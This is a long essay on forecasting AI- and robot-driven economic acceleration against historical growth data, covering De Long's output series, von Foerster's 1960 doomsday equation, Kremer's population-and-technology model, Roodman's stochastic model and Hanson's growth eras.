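# Forecasting AI and robotics progress against the long history of technological change

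## What is being forecast, and the two baselines history offers

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) and robots are mostly forecasts about the pace of technological change. In the United States, income per person has risen by about 2% a year for a century and a half, through electricity, the car and the computer, and some forecasters expect AI to continue that trend. Others expect machines that do the work of researchers, engineers and labourers to bring about a century of change in roughly a decade. Evidence about present-day AI can settle part of this disagreement. The rest requires history, because the plausibility of a speed-up depends on how fast change is happening now and how often it has sped up before.

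Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, takes the fast view. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports that he told the 20VC podcast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be like "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", taking a decade where the original took a century. By AGI he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. By October 2026 he expected one within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He has also become surer of the comparison. In August 2025 Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, quoted him with a "maybe" before the speed. By June 2026, in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, he multiplied the two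 tens to get a hundredfold and said that was probably an underestimate.

Max Roser (2023), of the statistics site Our World in Data, argues in *Technology over the long run* that intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so if artificial intelligence joins human intelligence in innovating, change that now takes decades might happen in a single year. The step from more intelligence to faster change is contestable, since research also needs laboratories, materials and time.

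Neither man says which quantity he expects to change. A forecast like theirs may concern capability (what a system can do in the laboratory), diffusion (how widely people use it), or output (how much more people produce with it). AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, has moved through these stages at very different speeds. Fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 protein structures. AlphaFold computes one in seconds, and DeepMind ran it on some 200 million proteins and put the results in a free public database. Hassabis counts three million users in 190 countries, which is very quick diffusion, though it helped that AlphaFold was free and as easy to use as a search engine.

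AI capability can advance in a given year without a matching rise in economic output. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs hopes to cut drug discovery from years to months but has not yet done so. In the Stanford conversation, Hassabis himself said that there ought to be twenty AlphaFolds by now and that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and do it. He also said that economists astound him by asking where AI is in the GDP figures, but their question is about output and is compatible with his view of AI's capability.

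### Growth rates, doubling times and baselines

A quantity that grows at a rate g each year has a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 35 years at 2%, a little over seven at 10%, and 2.6 at 30%. Much of the debate uses 30% a year as the threshold for "explosive growth" in gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year.

Growth is exponential when the growth rate stays constant. An economy of size 100 that grows 2% a year reaches 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings then last 35 years, 17.5 years, 8.75 years and so on. Their total never passes 70 years, so the formula reaches infinity in year 70. No real economy can do that, so the formula must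 fail at some point. The two patterns are hard to tell apart early on. After 17.5 years, halfway through the first doubling, the exponential economy stands at 141 and the hyperbolic one at 133.

The same arithmetic gives different growth rates for the Hassabis slogan, depending on how it is read. The more conventional series in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C* (De Long, 1998) has world output growing about 3.2-fold between 1800 and 1900. If that growth happened in ten years, output would grow 12% a year, well short of explosive. If the increase were also ten times larger, the rate would be about 37%. If "ten times" instead means ten times as many doublings in those ten years, world output would more than triple every year.

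A baseline is the past rate of change a forecaster starts from before considering what is special about the case. Someone forecasting American income per person ten years from now, knowing nothing about AI, would start from growth of 2% a year, or about 22% over the decade. A reference class is the set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply that baseline. Classing AI with running water, electricity, cars and the web gives a baseline of 2%, because American growth kept to that rate through all of them, while classing it with farming and the steam engine gives a baseline that includes jumps in the growth rate itself.

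Commenters on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued over how much reference classes are worth. One concern was that ten thousand years of economic life are too varied for a model with one variable and a few stable parameters. In reply, a commenter cited work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which found that taking an outside view, ignoring the particulars of the case, can improve foresight, at least about the near future. This finding is a good reason to use a reference class, but it doesn't help in choosing one.

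### Three ways to measure the speed of change

The most intuitive measure is a list of inventions with dates. Roser's timeline begins with stone tools 3.4 million years ago and draws time as a spiral, with 200,000 years to each turn. People control fire 2.4 million years after the first stone tools. Farming, writing and the wheel all fall within the last 12,000 years, several thousand years apart, and Roser had to unroll the spiral to fit them in, then stretch the scale again from 1800. The Moon landing came only 66 years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, and many people lived to see both. At face value, the gap between landmarks shrank from 2.4 million years to 66, a factor of about 36,000.

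Some of that shrinkage comes from how people make lists. Old evidence decays, and what survives is found by luck. Inventions in fibre, hide or wood mostly left nothing to dig up. In December 2025 archaeologists reported signs of deliberate fire-making about 400,000 years ago at Barnham in eastern England. The earliest confirmed evidence until then was about 50,000 years old, according to PBS's *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds* (2025). Roser's much older date is for controlling fire, and World Archaeology's *Earliest evidence of fire-making* (2026) separates making fire from the opportunistic use of wildfire, which probably began over a million years ago.

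Older entries are also coarser. Roser's thread on communication lists writing, paper, the printing press, the telegraph, the telephone, radio, the Internet and smartphones, and five of those eight came after 1800. Farming gets a single entry, though it covers the domestication of many crops and animals over thousands of years. Someone compiling a similar list in the year 4000 might well put the telegraph, the telephone and the smartphone in one entry.

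The futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known argument from such lists in *The Singularity Is Near*. He plotted the shrinking gaps between milestones as evidence that a "singularity", a point of runaway change, lies ahead. His date for it, 2045, depends strongly on his projection of computing power. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled the lists Kurzweil used, had a low opinion of them. Modis (2006) wrote in *The Singularity Myth* that two of his fourteen sets of milestones were not independent of the others. One had come to him without dates, which he supplied himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Only one set covered the whole span with dates, and each specialist gave extra weight to his own field. Two versions of Modis's own curve put the next milestone 13.4 years and 38 years after 1995, which he considered good agreement for such a crude method.

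Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) made a simpler check by extending Kurzweil's chart to 2005. The chart had stopped about thirty years before his book came out, and the extension implied a major, paradigm-changing invention roughly every week. A list that includes more inventions the closer it gets to its compiler's lifetime will produce a curve like that whatever the true pace. Such a list can't show how large the acceleration is, but some of it is surely real, because no plausible number of lost inventions could fill 2.4 million years at the twentieth century's rate.

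Total output adds up everything people produce, so using it doesn't require picking landmarks. But for most of history nobody kept accounts. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, one by De Long and one by the Maddison Project, which continues the work of the economist Angus Maddison.

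De Long estimated world output by multiplying population by income per person. He took population from an earlier series, with 125,000 people in one million BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 900 million in 1800. He had no world income figures for the years before 1820, so he inferred income from population growth, based on the pattern from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, when population grew faster when income was higher. His early output estimates therefore use the same population guesses twice, once for population and once to infer income.

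Estimates of early population and income are weak. The economic historian Gregory Clark called Maddison's figures before 1820 "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages". Maddison's population figures before 1500 draw heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, judges the atlas's numbers for that period to be "little more than guesses" for most countries. De Long remarked that the various authorities' estimates agree closely, but that this doesn't make them correct. Income estimates are no better. The Maddison Project puts income in Roman Italy in the year 1 at $1,407 a head, in 2011 dollars. Asterisk's *We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* traces that figure to a 2009 paper that used one wheat price for all of Roman Egypt and three sources for unskilled wages.

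New goods also complicate the estimates. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of the world's spending in the 1990s went on things that did not exist in 1800. He adjusted for this, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, by crediting the period since 1800 with a further fourfold gain. World output in 1800 was $175 billion in 1990 dollars with the adjustment and $650 billion without it. The table uses the unadjusted series, and the doubling times are calculated from De Long's figures.

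| Period | World output, start to end (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 0.04 to 1.38 | about 200,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1.38 to 69 | 1,800 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 69 to 218 | 900 years |
| 1500 to 1800 | 218 to 650 | 190 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 650 to 2,052 | 60 years |
| 1900 to 1950 | 2,052 to 5,379 | 36 years |
| 1950 to 2000 | 5,379 to 38,282 | 18 years |

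The fall in doubling time from 200,000 years to 18 would survive almost any error in the early figures, but its smoothness would not. If true output in the year 1 was double De Long's estimate, the doubling time was about 1,500 years before that date and about 2,300 years over the next fifteen centuries, which is a slowdown instead of an acceleration. A commenter under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* conceded much the same, calling the population data between AD 1 and 1500 very noisy and accepting that the case for continuous acceleration loses a data point without them.

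The performance of a single technology is far easier to measure. The economist William Nordhaus burned sesame oil in an antique Roman lamp and got 17.5 lumen-hours of light per 1,000 British thermal units of fuel energy. According to Asterisk's account, a tallow candle in 1800 gave about 22, a quarter more than the lamp, and a fluorescent bulb in 1992 gave 20,011. The average worker had to work 5.4 hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours in 1800 and 0.00012 hours in 1992, a 45,000-fold fall. By the usual figures, American income per person rose about fourteenfold over the same years. Conventional output statistics leave out most of the improvement in light. When Nordhaus assumed that a cautious share of other goods had improved in a similar way, he estimated that real wages rose by 4,000% over the period, compared with the usual figure of 1,363%.

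But the analyst chooses which technology to measure, and a technology can improve quickly for decades while the economy grows slowly. The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled every two years from the early 1970s, according to Modis, which is a 32-fold gain per decade. American income per person meanwhile kept rising by about a fifth per decade. Most of the steep curves in AI likewise track what particular systems can do and don't directly measure economic output.

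### Two starting points

In November 2026, the economist Basil Halperin described two possible baselines in *Macrohistory in Six Facts*. Output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 2% a year for 150 years, apart from a temporary dip during the Great Depression. This is frontier growth, meaning growth in the countries with the most advanced technology, and neither electricity nor the web changed its rate. World output as a whole, however, took about 100,000 years to double in the distant past and now takes about 35. Halperin asks whether a forecaster should anchor to the 150 steady years or to the million-year record of shrinking doubling times, but he leaves the question open.

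The two records measure different things, which makes it harder to choose between them. Halperin explains that before the Industrial Revolution, any rise in wages let more children survive until the larger population had pushed wages back to subsistence. Better technology therefore produced more people but hardly any more income per person, a point *The False Calm Before Steam* by DeLong also discusses. The natural measure of technology is total output for that period and output per person for the modern one. Halperin's 35-year doubling time corresponds to 2% annual growth, the American rate per person. In DeLong's series, total world output doubled faster, about every 18 years between 1950 and 2000, because population was also growing and poorer countries were catching up.

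Fitting a century of American growth into a decade would take growth of about 22% a year. That is eleven times the normal rate on the steady baseline, and nothing since 1870 comes close. Such growth looks less strange against the long baseline. Since the year 1, the doubling time in the table has shortened by a factor of between 1.7 and about 5 from one row to the next. One more step of that size would bring it to roughly four to eleven years, or growth of roughly 7% to 20% a year.

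The long record has a problem at its recent end as well as its early one. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that growth has fallen far behind the old accelerating trend over the last half-century. In De Long's figures, world output doubled about every 15 years between 1950 and 1970 and about every 21 years between 1970 and 2000. AI Impacts declined to say which trend deserves more weight. The steady record begins after the last great acceleration, so it contains no example of the kind of acceleration a forecaster would use it to rule out. On Halperin's figures, growth before the Industrial Revolution was about 0.01% a year, and a forecaster in 1750 using that rate would have expected people to be 1% richer a century later.

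## Growth that speeds up as the economy gets larger

The long record of shrinking doubling times is a better guide to the future if the shrinking had a cause that still operates. The cause usually proposed is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. If this loop exists, growth rates should rise with the size of the population or the economy.

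The loop depends on what economists call the nonrivalry of ideas. Any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, though they can't all use the same plough, and inventing it takes the same effort however many people use the idea. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a billion people come up with a thousand times as many inventions as a million people, and everyone can use all of them. A larger economy also helps inventions get built. Jason Crawford's newsletter Roots of Progress gives the example of the threshing machine, which appears in English royal documents as early as 1636 but which farmers widely adopted only in the mid-1800s. Earlier inventors lacked machine tools, investors, newspapers to advertise in and railways to deliver the product. A larger and richer economy eventually supplied all of these.

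### An equation that reaches infinity

Let N be the size of the population, or of the economy. The hypothesis says that the amount added to N each year is

dN/dt = a · N^(1+k)

where a and k are constants. Dividing both sides by N gives the percentage growth rate, which is a · N^k. If k is 0, growth is exponential, and if k is above 0, it is hyperbolic. If k is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

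The case k = 1 is easy to solve. The equation dN/dt = aN² is equivalent to saying that 1/N falls by the fixed amount a every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount hits zero on a definite date, which we can call T, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. The solution is

N = 1 / (a · (T − t))

When k is 1, N doubles whenever the time left until it reaches infinity, T − t, halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), which is 1% a year with a century left and 10% with a decade left. N also reaches infinity on a definite date for any other positive k, but each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the last, or about 68% as long if k is 0.55.

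### The doomsday forecast of 1960

In November 1960, three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois put a date on T. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with fruit flies in milk bottles, whose numbers level off because more flies means more competition. People can communicate and cooperate, they argued, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming its limits. They let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They got

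N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent 0.99 is the reciprocal of k in the equation above, so k is almost exactly 1. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%, and the authors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. They argued that earlier forecasters could have used the same method with improving accuracy. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the date and Napoleon within 30.

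Von Foerster chose Friday 13 November because it was his birthday. It is harder to say how much of the rest was a joke. MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's archived papers and found that he was confused too. Von Foerster wrote a withering reply to a letter about the article, then learned just before publication that the letter was a joke. But the formula makes definite predictions, which the table compares with the actual figures. Those up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, with 1975 interpolated between 1970 and 1980. The last actual figure is a little below the 8.3 billion that Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) gave for October 2026.

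| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | about 4.1 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2025 | 96 | about 8.2 |

In 1975 the formula was about 11% too low, but demographers at the time did worse. According to Nautilus, an October 2026 essay in *Science* by Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that the hyperbolic curve consistently beat conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége* (2026) attributes the boom to medicine, sanitation and better food supplies, which let many more children survive before families responded by having fewer. An accelerating curve therefore fit that period better than one that levelled off.

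The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", since population growth reached its all-time peak in the 1960s. The formula implied growth of about 1.9% a year in 1975 and 2.4% in 1985. Kremer's figures show actual growth of 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.8% in the 1980s, so growth had stopped following the formula by about 1975. But the population had moved ahead of the formula in the boom years and took almost two decades to lose that lead, so the forecast still looked on track to anyone who checked it against the total population. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, calculated that the world was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday* (2026) puts the population behind the formula from about 1993.

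Birchenall argues that von Foerster took the demographic conditions of his own time to be permanent. He writes that someone in 200 BC who extrapolated the trends of the Neolithic would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000. Von Foerster and colleagues did propose a way to avoid their predicted doomsday, a control mechanism or "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK, though nobody built a global mechanism to lower it. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna to mark the predicted day.

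Modern data split von Foerster's single curve across two thousand years into two. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko plotted 1/N against time, where N is world population, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line falling to zero. The data from 1700 to 2000 follow such a line, which would reach zero, meaning infinite population, in 2030. Before 1700 the data follow a much slower curve, which would have given the world only 0.8 billion people today and reached infinity in 3130. Yakovenko concludes that the annual increase in population quadrupled around 1693 and attributes the change to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels.

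After 2000 the line bends away from zero. Yakovenko fitted a curve with a rounded peak to the bend and forecast that population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030. Popular Science's figure for October 2026 is already above that maximum, which casts doubt on the forecast. The United Nations projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo. Yakovenko's forecast depends on the assumption that population will fall symmetrically to its rise, which the data up to 2023 could not test.

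### Kremer's test over a million years

Von Foerster and colleagues explained their curve with a loose argument about cooperation, and the economist Michael Kremer later supplied an economic mechanism. In his model, output depends on technology, labour and a fixed amount of land, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. Population growth therefore keeps pushing income back to subsistence, as in Halperin's account, and population tracks technology. Technology's growth rate is in turn proportional to population, because more people means more potential inventors. These two relationships make the growth rate of population proportional to population, which is the k = 1 equation.

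The model applies to the world as a whole because knowledge can travel. Belgium, in Kremer's example, had fewer people than Zaire but had access to technologies invented by at least as many people. To test the prediction, Kremer used estimates of world population for 37 intervals from one million BC to 1990 and regressed the population growth rate in each interval on the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error of 0.03. The intercept was close to zero, as the model requires. If technology had improved at its own pace regardless of population, the slope would have been zero. When Kremer estimated the exponent k from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the method and the end date.

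The regression line already overestimated recent population growth. With 4.45 billion people in 1980, it implies growth of 2.3% a year over the following decade, but actual growth was 1.8%. Kremer expected growth rates to fall eventually because of rising incomes.

Kremer's second test compares regions that were cut off from each other, so it does not depend on the shape of a curve. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, and the people in them had almost no contact until about 1500. Regions with more land had more people at the start, so if the loop is real, they should have ended up with better technology and denser populations. His estimates for about 1500 are below.

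| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Old World had the most advanced technology, the Americas had farming, cities and calendars, and the people of mainland Australia hunted and gathered. The Tasmanians lacked some of the mainland's tools, including the boomerang, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

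This is the most persuasive part of the paper, because it compares separate societies and doesn't rest on a guess about world population in 5000 BC. But there are only five regions, and they differed in climate, soil and the plants and animals people could domesticate, as well as in size. The comparison also supports the direction of the effect much better than it supports the equation. When Kremer set the model to reproduce the density of the Old World, it predicted 0.056 people per km² in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate, and it needed a feedback about six times as strong as the one he had measured in the world data.

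### Roodman's model of random history

In 2020, the economist David Roodman revisited the question in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He used output instead of population because he thought it a better indicator of how much a society can innovate. His series runs from 10,000 BC, when output was $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 each in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion.

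A plague leaves fewer people to have ideas, so its damage carries forward, but a smooth curve treats plagues, wars and inventions as errors around a fixed path. To account for such lasting effects, Roodman used stochastic calculus, the mathematics of quantities that change randomly over time. In his model, the growth rate depends on a power of current output, and random shocks occur continually, each altering the starting point for everything after it. He fitted the model to the data and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. One of the first twenty reached its explosion before 3000 BC, and others had not done so by AD 5000.

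Real history mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. When Roodman started the simulations from the 2019 level of output, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range measures only the uncertainty in the median, so output in a single simulation can become infinite well outside it. The estimated chance that output would never become infinite was negligible. None of these figures accounts for the possibility that the model is wrong.

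The date when growth would become explosive, by passing 30% a year, is more useful than 2047. On the smooth line that Roodman drew towards 2047, output is $500 trillion ten years before the end and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, which implies that growth passes 30% around 2040. The same line implies growth of more than 6% a year in 2019, but by Roodman's figures world output had doubled since 2000, which is about 3.7% a year. Growth had therefore already fallen below the line, and would have to return to it for his forecast to hold.

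Roodman tested for such departures. He fitted the model only to the data up to 1700 and used it to simulate output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even when he gave the model all the earlier data. The four points since 1990 were all unusually low. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the nineteenth-century surge, which is weak evidence on its own. But if the model were right, high and low values should be scattered at random, and three high values in a row followed later by four low ones are hard to attribute to chance.

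Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a forecast. Standard growth models avoid the problem by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, regardless of what happens in the economy. If people can invest in technology as they invest in factories, the stability disappears. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If it doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as much labour, capital and skills and each unit is twice as productive. If it then invests four times as much over the next generation, all four triple and output rises ninefold, to 36.

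An unstable system can also collapse. When Roodman's model included natural resources that the economy uses up as it grows, the explosion came a thousand years sooner and then turned into a crash as resources ran out. He also points out that new technologies take time to spread, which keeps a real economy from reaching infinite size, though it could still become enormous. The claim that growth is unstable is easier to defend than the predicted date of the explosion. If it is true, we can't be confident that growth will stay at 2% forever, but it doesn't imply any particular probability of an acceleration by 2040.

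### Garfinkel's objections and the replies

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made the case against hyperbolic growth on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Roodman replied. Garfinkel first objects to the data. Most figures for the ancient world are guesses, and the series are less independent than they look. Kremer took his population estimates from 10,000 BC to 1900 from the 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones, and De Long took his population figures from Kremer, as What We Owe the Future notes, so agreement between the two series is only partly independent evidence. Kremer also repeated the regression on three other published series and got a positive slope each time, though one of them had only five observations.

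Roodman concedes that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. The economist Paul Romer, whom Crawford quotes, showed without any ancient data that growth must have been slower in the past. If income per person had grown 2% a year for the thousand years before 2000, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000, far too little to live on. But growth would also have been slower in the past if the growth rate had been constant until 1800 and then jumped once.

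Evidence of a gradual acceleration must come from the period between the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution. On Kremer's figures, population rose 3.6-fold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have risen about 1,800-fold over the previous 10,000 years, from fewer than 100,000 people. Kremer's figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million, which implies that growth was slower before AD 1. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a version of this argument in the same exchange. The gap between 100,000 and 4 million looks too wide to be measurement error, but it depends heavily on the figure for AD 1. If 290 million people were alive then instead of 170 million, population grew at the same rate in both periods.

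Garfinkel also argues that a good fit proves little. He says Kremer's main regression shows only that population growth has increased over time, which everyone already knew. The effective number of observations is small, because ten of Kremer's 37 intervals largely determine the slope. Those ten start in 1850 or later, when both population and growth were far larger than before. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to the population data before 1700, he got a value of k between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which corresponds to ordinary exponential growth, and excludes Kremer's value of 1.

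Roodman had two replies. First, any curve fits if the errors can take any shape, so the test is whether they look random and independent. Kremer had checked this, so Roodman thought the criticism was overstated. However, successive errors in Kremer's regression were correlated, which Kremer thought might come from a break in the pattern around 200 BC. Second, Roodman objected that Garfinkel was testing the wrong value, since a singularity needs only a k above 0. Roodman's own estimate for world output was about 0.55. The objection is correct, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because noisy data can't easily distinguish a small positive k from zero.

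Garfinkel prefers an alternative in which foraging, farming and industrial societies grew in different ways, with a jump between them. He collected studies that estimate ancient populations from radiocarbon dates, and they suggest that population surged in different regions when intensive farming began there. He gave about a one-in-three chance that these studies provide no useful evidence on the question. Roodman called this his favourite part of the critique. He accepted that the accelerations may have come in episodes, as his own model's failure in the nineteenth century suggests, and thought there was a significant chance that all of them are over.

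Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, had used Roodman's work to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In his reply, Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he says accelerating growth is a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past data. He argues that his case depends less on this fit than it seems, because the main rival model, the economist Robin Hanson's sequence of distinct growth modes, also projects a dramatic acceleration this century. He admits that his case would be somewhat weaker without the fit, and that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern. His reply shows that an objection to the smooth curve isn't an argument for steady growth, but a projection from two past jumps is even less secure than a curve through 37 intervals.

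### How falling birth rates broke the loop

Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. According to Roodman, it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

Kremer's full model explains this without any shortage of food or land. While technology improves slowly, population keeps pace and income stays near subsistence. As technology speeds up, population can't grow fast enough to absorb the gains, and income per person starts to rise. Above some level of income, families choose to have fewer children, because higher wages mean parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, and because they spend more on educating each child. After that point, better ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer leads to a larger population.

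Since the number of potential inventors no longer rises with output, the acceleration stops. Growth may also slow. In a version of the idea production function that Kremer took from the economist Charles Jones, each discovery makes the next percentage improvement harder to achieve. A constant number of researchers then produces slower and slower growth, and only a growing number can keep it steady. With the values Kremer estimated, technology in the long run improves at twice the growth rate of population. Population growth of 1% a year gives 2% technological growth, and zero population growth eventually gives none. Countries can delay this by moving more of their people into research, but the share can't rise above 100%. On this account, steady growth depended on the population boom as much as hyperbolic growth did, so the United Nations' projected population peak in 2084 is a problem for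 both baselines.

Some of those who expect an acceleration think AI could restore the link between economic output and the number of inventors. Industrial machinery lets fewer people produce more, but it doesn't invent anything. An AI system that did research could be copied, and a richer economy could pay for more copies. Adding a researcher would then take as long as building chips and power plants, instead of the twenty-odd years needed to raise and educate a person. Karnofsky bases this argument on growth theory and treats the historical data as additional support. Roodman also calls AI the most plausible channel for another economic explosion.

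The argument requires AI to replace researchers in enough tasks that the remaining human tasks don't limit the pace of research, a condition that models of AI and labour treat in detail. It also requires research effort to grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. The population record provides little evidence on either condition, because every additional inventor in the million years Kremer studied was a person who had to eat, grow up and learn from other people.

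## Separate growth eras and the Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Robin Hanson reads the long record as a sequence of separate eras, each with its own constant growth rate, instead of one accelerating curve. In his account, growth speeds up only when a much faster way of growing takes over the economy. If he is right, 150 years of steady growth at the frontier are to be expected in the middle of an era and give little indication of when the next one will begin.

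### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) takes De Long's series for world output and replaces its oldest population figures with estimates from genetics, which suggest that about 10,000 people were alive two million years ago. It then models output as the sum of several parts, each growing at its own constant rate. A fast-growing part can go unnoticed for a long time. For example, if an old economy of size 100 doubles every 900 years and a new sector of size 1 doubles every 60, the new sector is still only about 3% of the total after a century. It overtakes the old economy after about 430 years, and within a few more doublings of the new sector, the whole economy is growing at nearly the new sector's rate.

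A sum of four parts missed the data by 1.8% on average, while the best hyperbolic curve missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Some of that advantage comes from flexibility, since the sum has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. Hanson preferred a version with three parts, which he called hunting, farming and industry. It combines an old part x and a new part y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

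where a sets how abruptly the new part takes over. If a is 1, this is the plain sum. If a is very large, output equals whichever part is larger, so the economy switches at once. As a approaches 0, the transition becomes extremely slow. Hanson's best fit put a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. His explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry, and industry in turn improved farming.

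In 2026 he restated the eras in round numbers on his blog, Overcoming Bias, along with two earlier ones for the growth of genomes and of animal brains. The last three columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Era | Doubling time | Duration | Doublings | Speed-up over the era before | Next era's doubling time if that speed-up happens again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes | 400 million years | 4 billion years | 10 | | |
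| Brains | 35 million years | 500 million years | 14 | 11-fold | 1.8 years |
| Foragers | 250,000 years | 2 million years | 8 | 140-fold | 7 weeks |
| Farmers | 1,000 years | 8,000 years | 8 | 250-fold | 1 month |
| Industry | 20 years | 140 years so far | 7 | 50-fold | 5 months |

Hanson projects from this pattern that a new era will begin in the next century, with the economy doubling every month or less, and he thinks digital minds are a reasonable guess at the cause. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. By his round numbers, a one-month doubling time would require a repeat of the largest of the four speed-ups. A repeat of the most recent one would mean doubling every five months. Even a repeat of the smallest would mean growth of almost 50% a year, well above the threshold for explosive growth.

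The timing is much vaguer. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as one of the earlier eras, it will end between 20 and roughly 150 years from now. The same method in the original paper produced dates from 1963 to 2162, three of which had already passed when Hanson wrote it. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list that June, Hanson (1998) had expected the new era "within the next 50 years or so", with a doubling time between one month and four years, but 28 years later he allows another century.

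### How much two transitions can show

The economic record contains only two of these transitions, because genomes and brains aren't measures of output. Two cases are too few to show how much speed-ups vary, and the number of cases depends on how the analyst divides history. Hanson's four-part sum fits almost as well as his three-part version, but it includes an extra era between 1730 and 1903, with a doubling time of 58 years, that he found hard to interpret. This era splits the speed-up from farming to industry into a 15-fold step and a 4-fold step. The next era's doubling time could then be anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. With a four-year doubling time, the economy would grow 19% a year, achieving close to a century of American growth in a decade. With a doubling time of two and a half weeks, it would grow more than a million-fold in a year.

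The three-part version gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the transition to industry was slow and would be only half complete in 2020. He divided the 6.3 years by past speed-ups to project that output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next era. But world output has doubled only about every 20 years since 1970, and Hanson now uses 20 years himself. By December 2000, Hanson (2000) was already saying that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a fast era.

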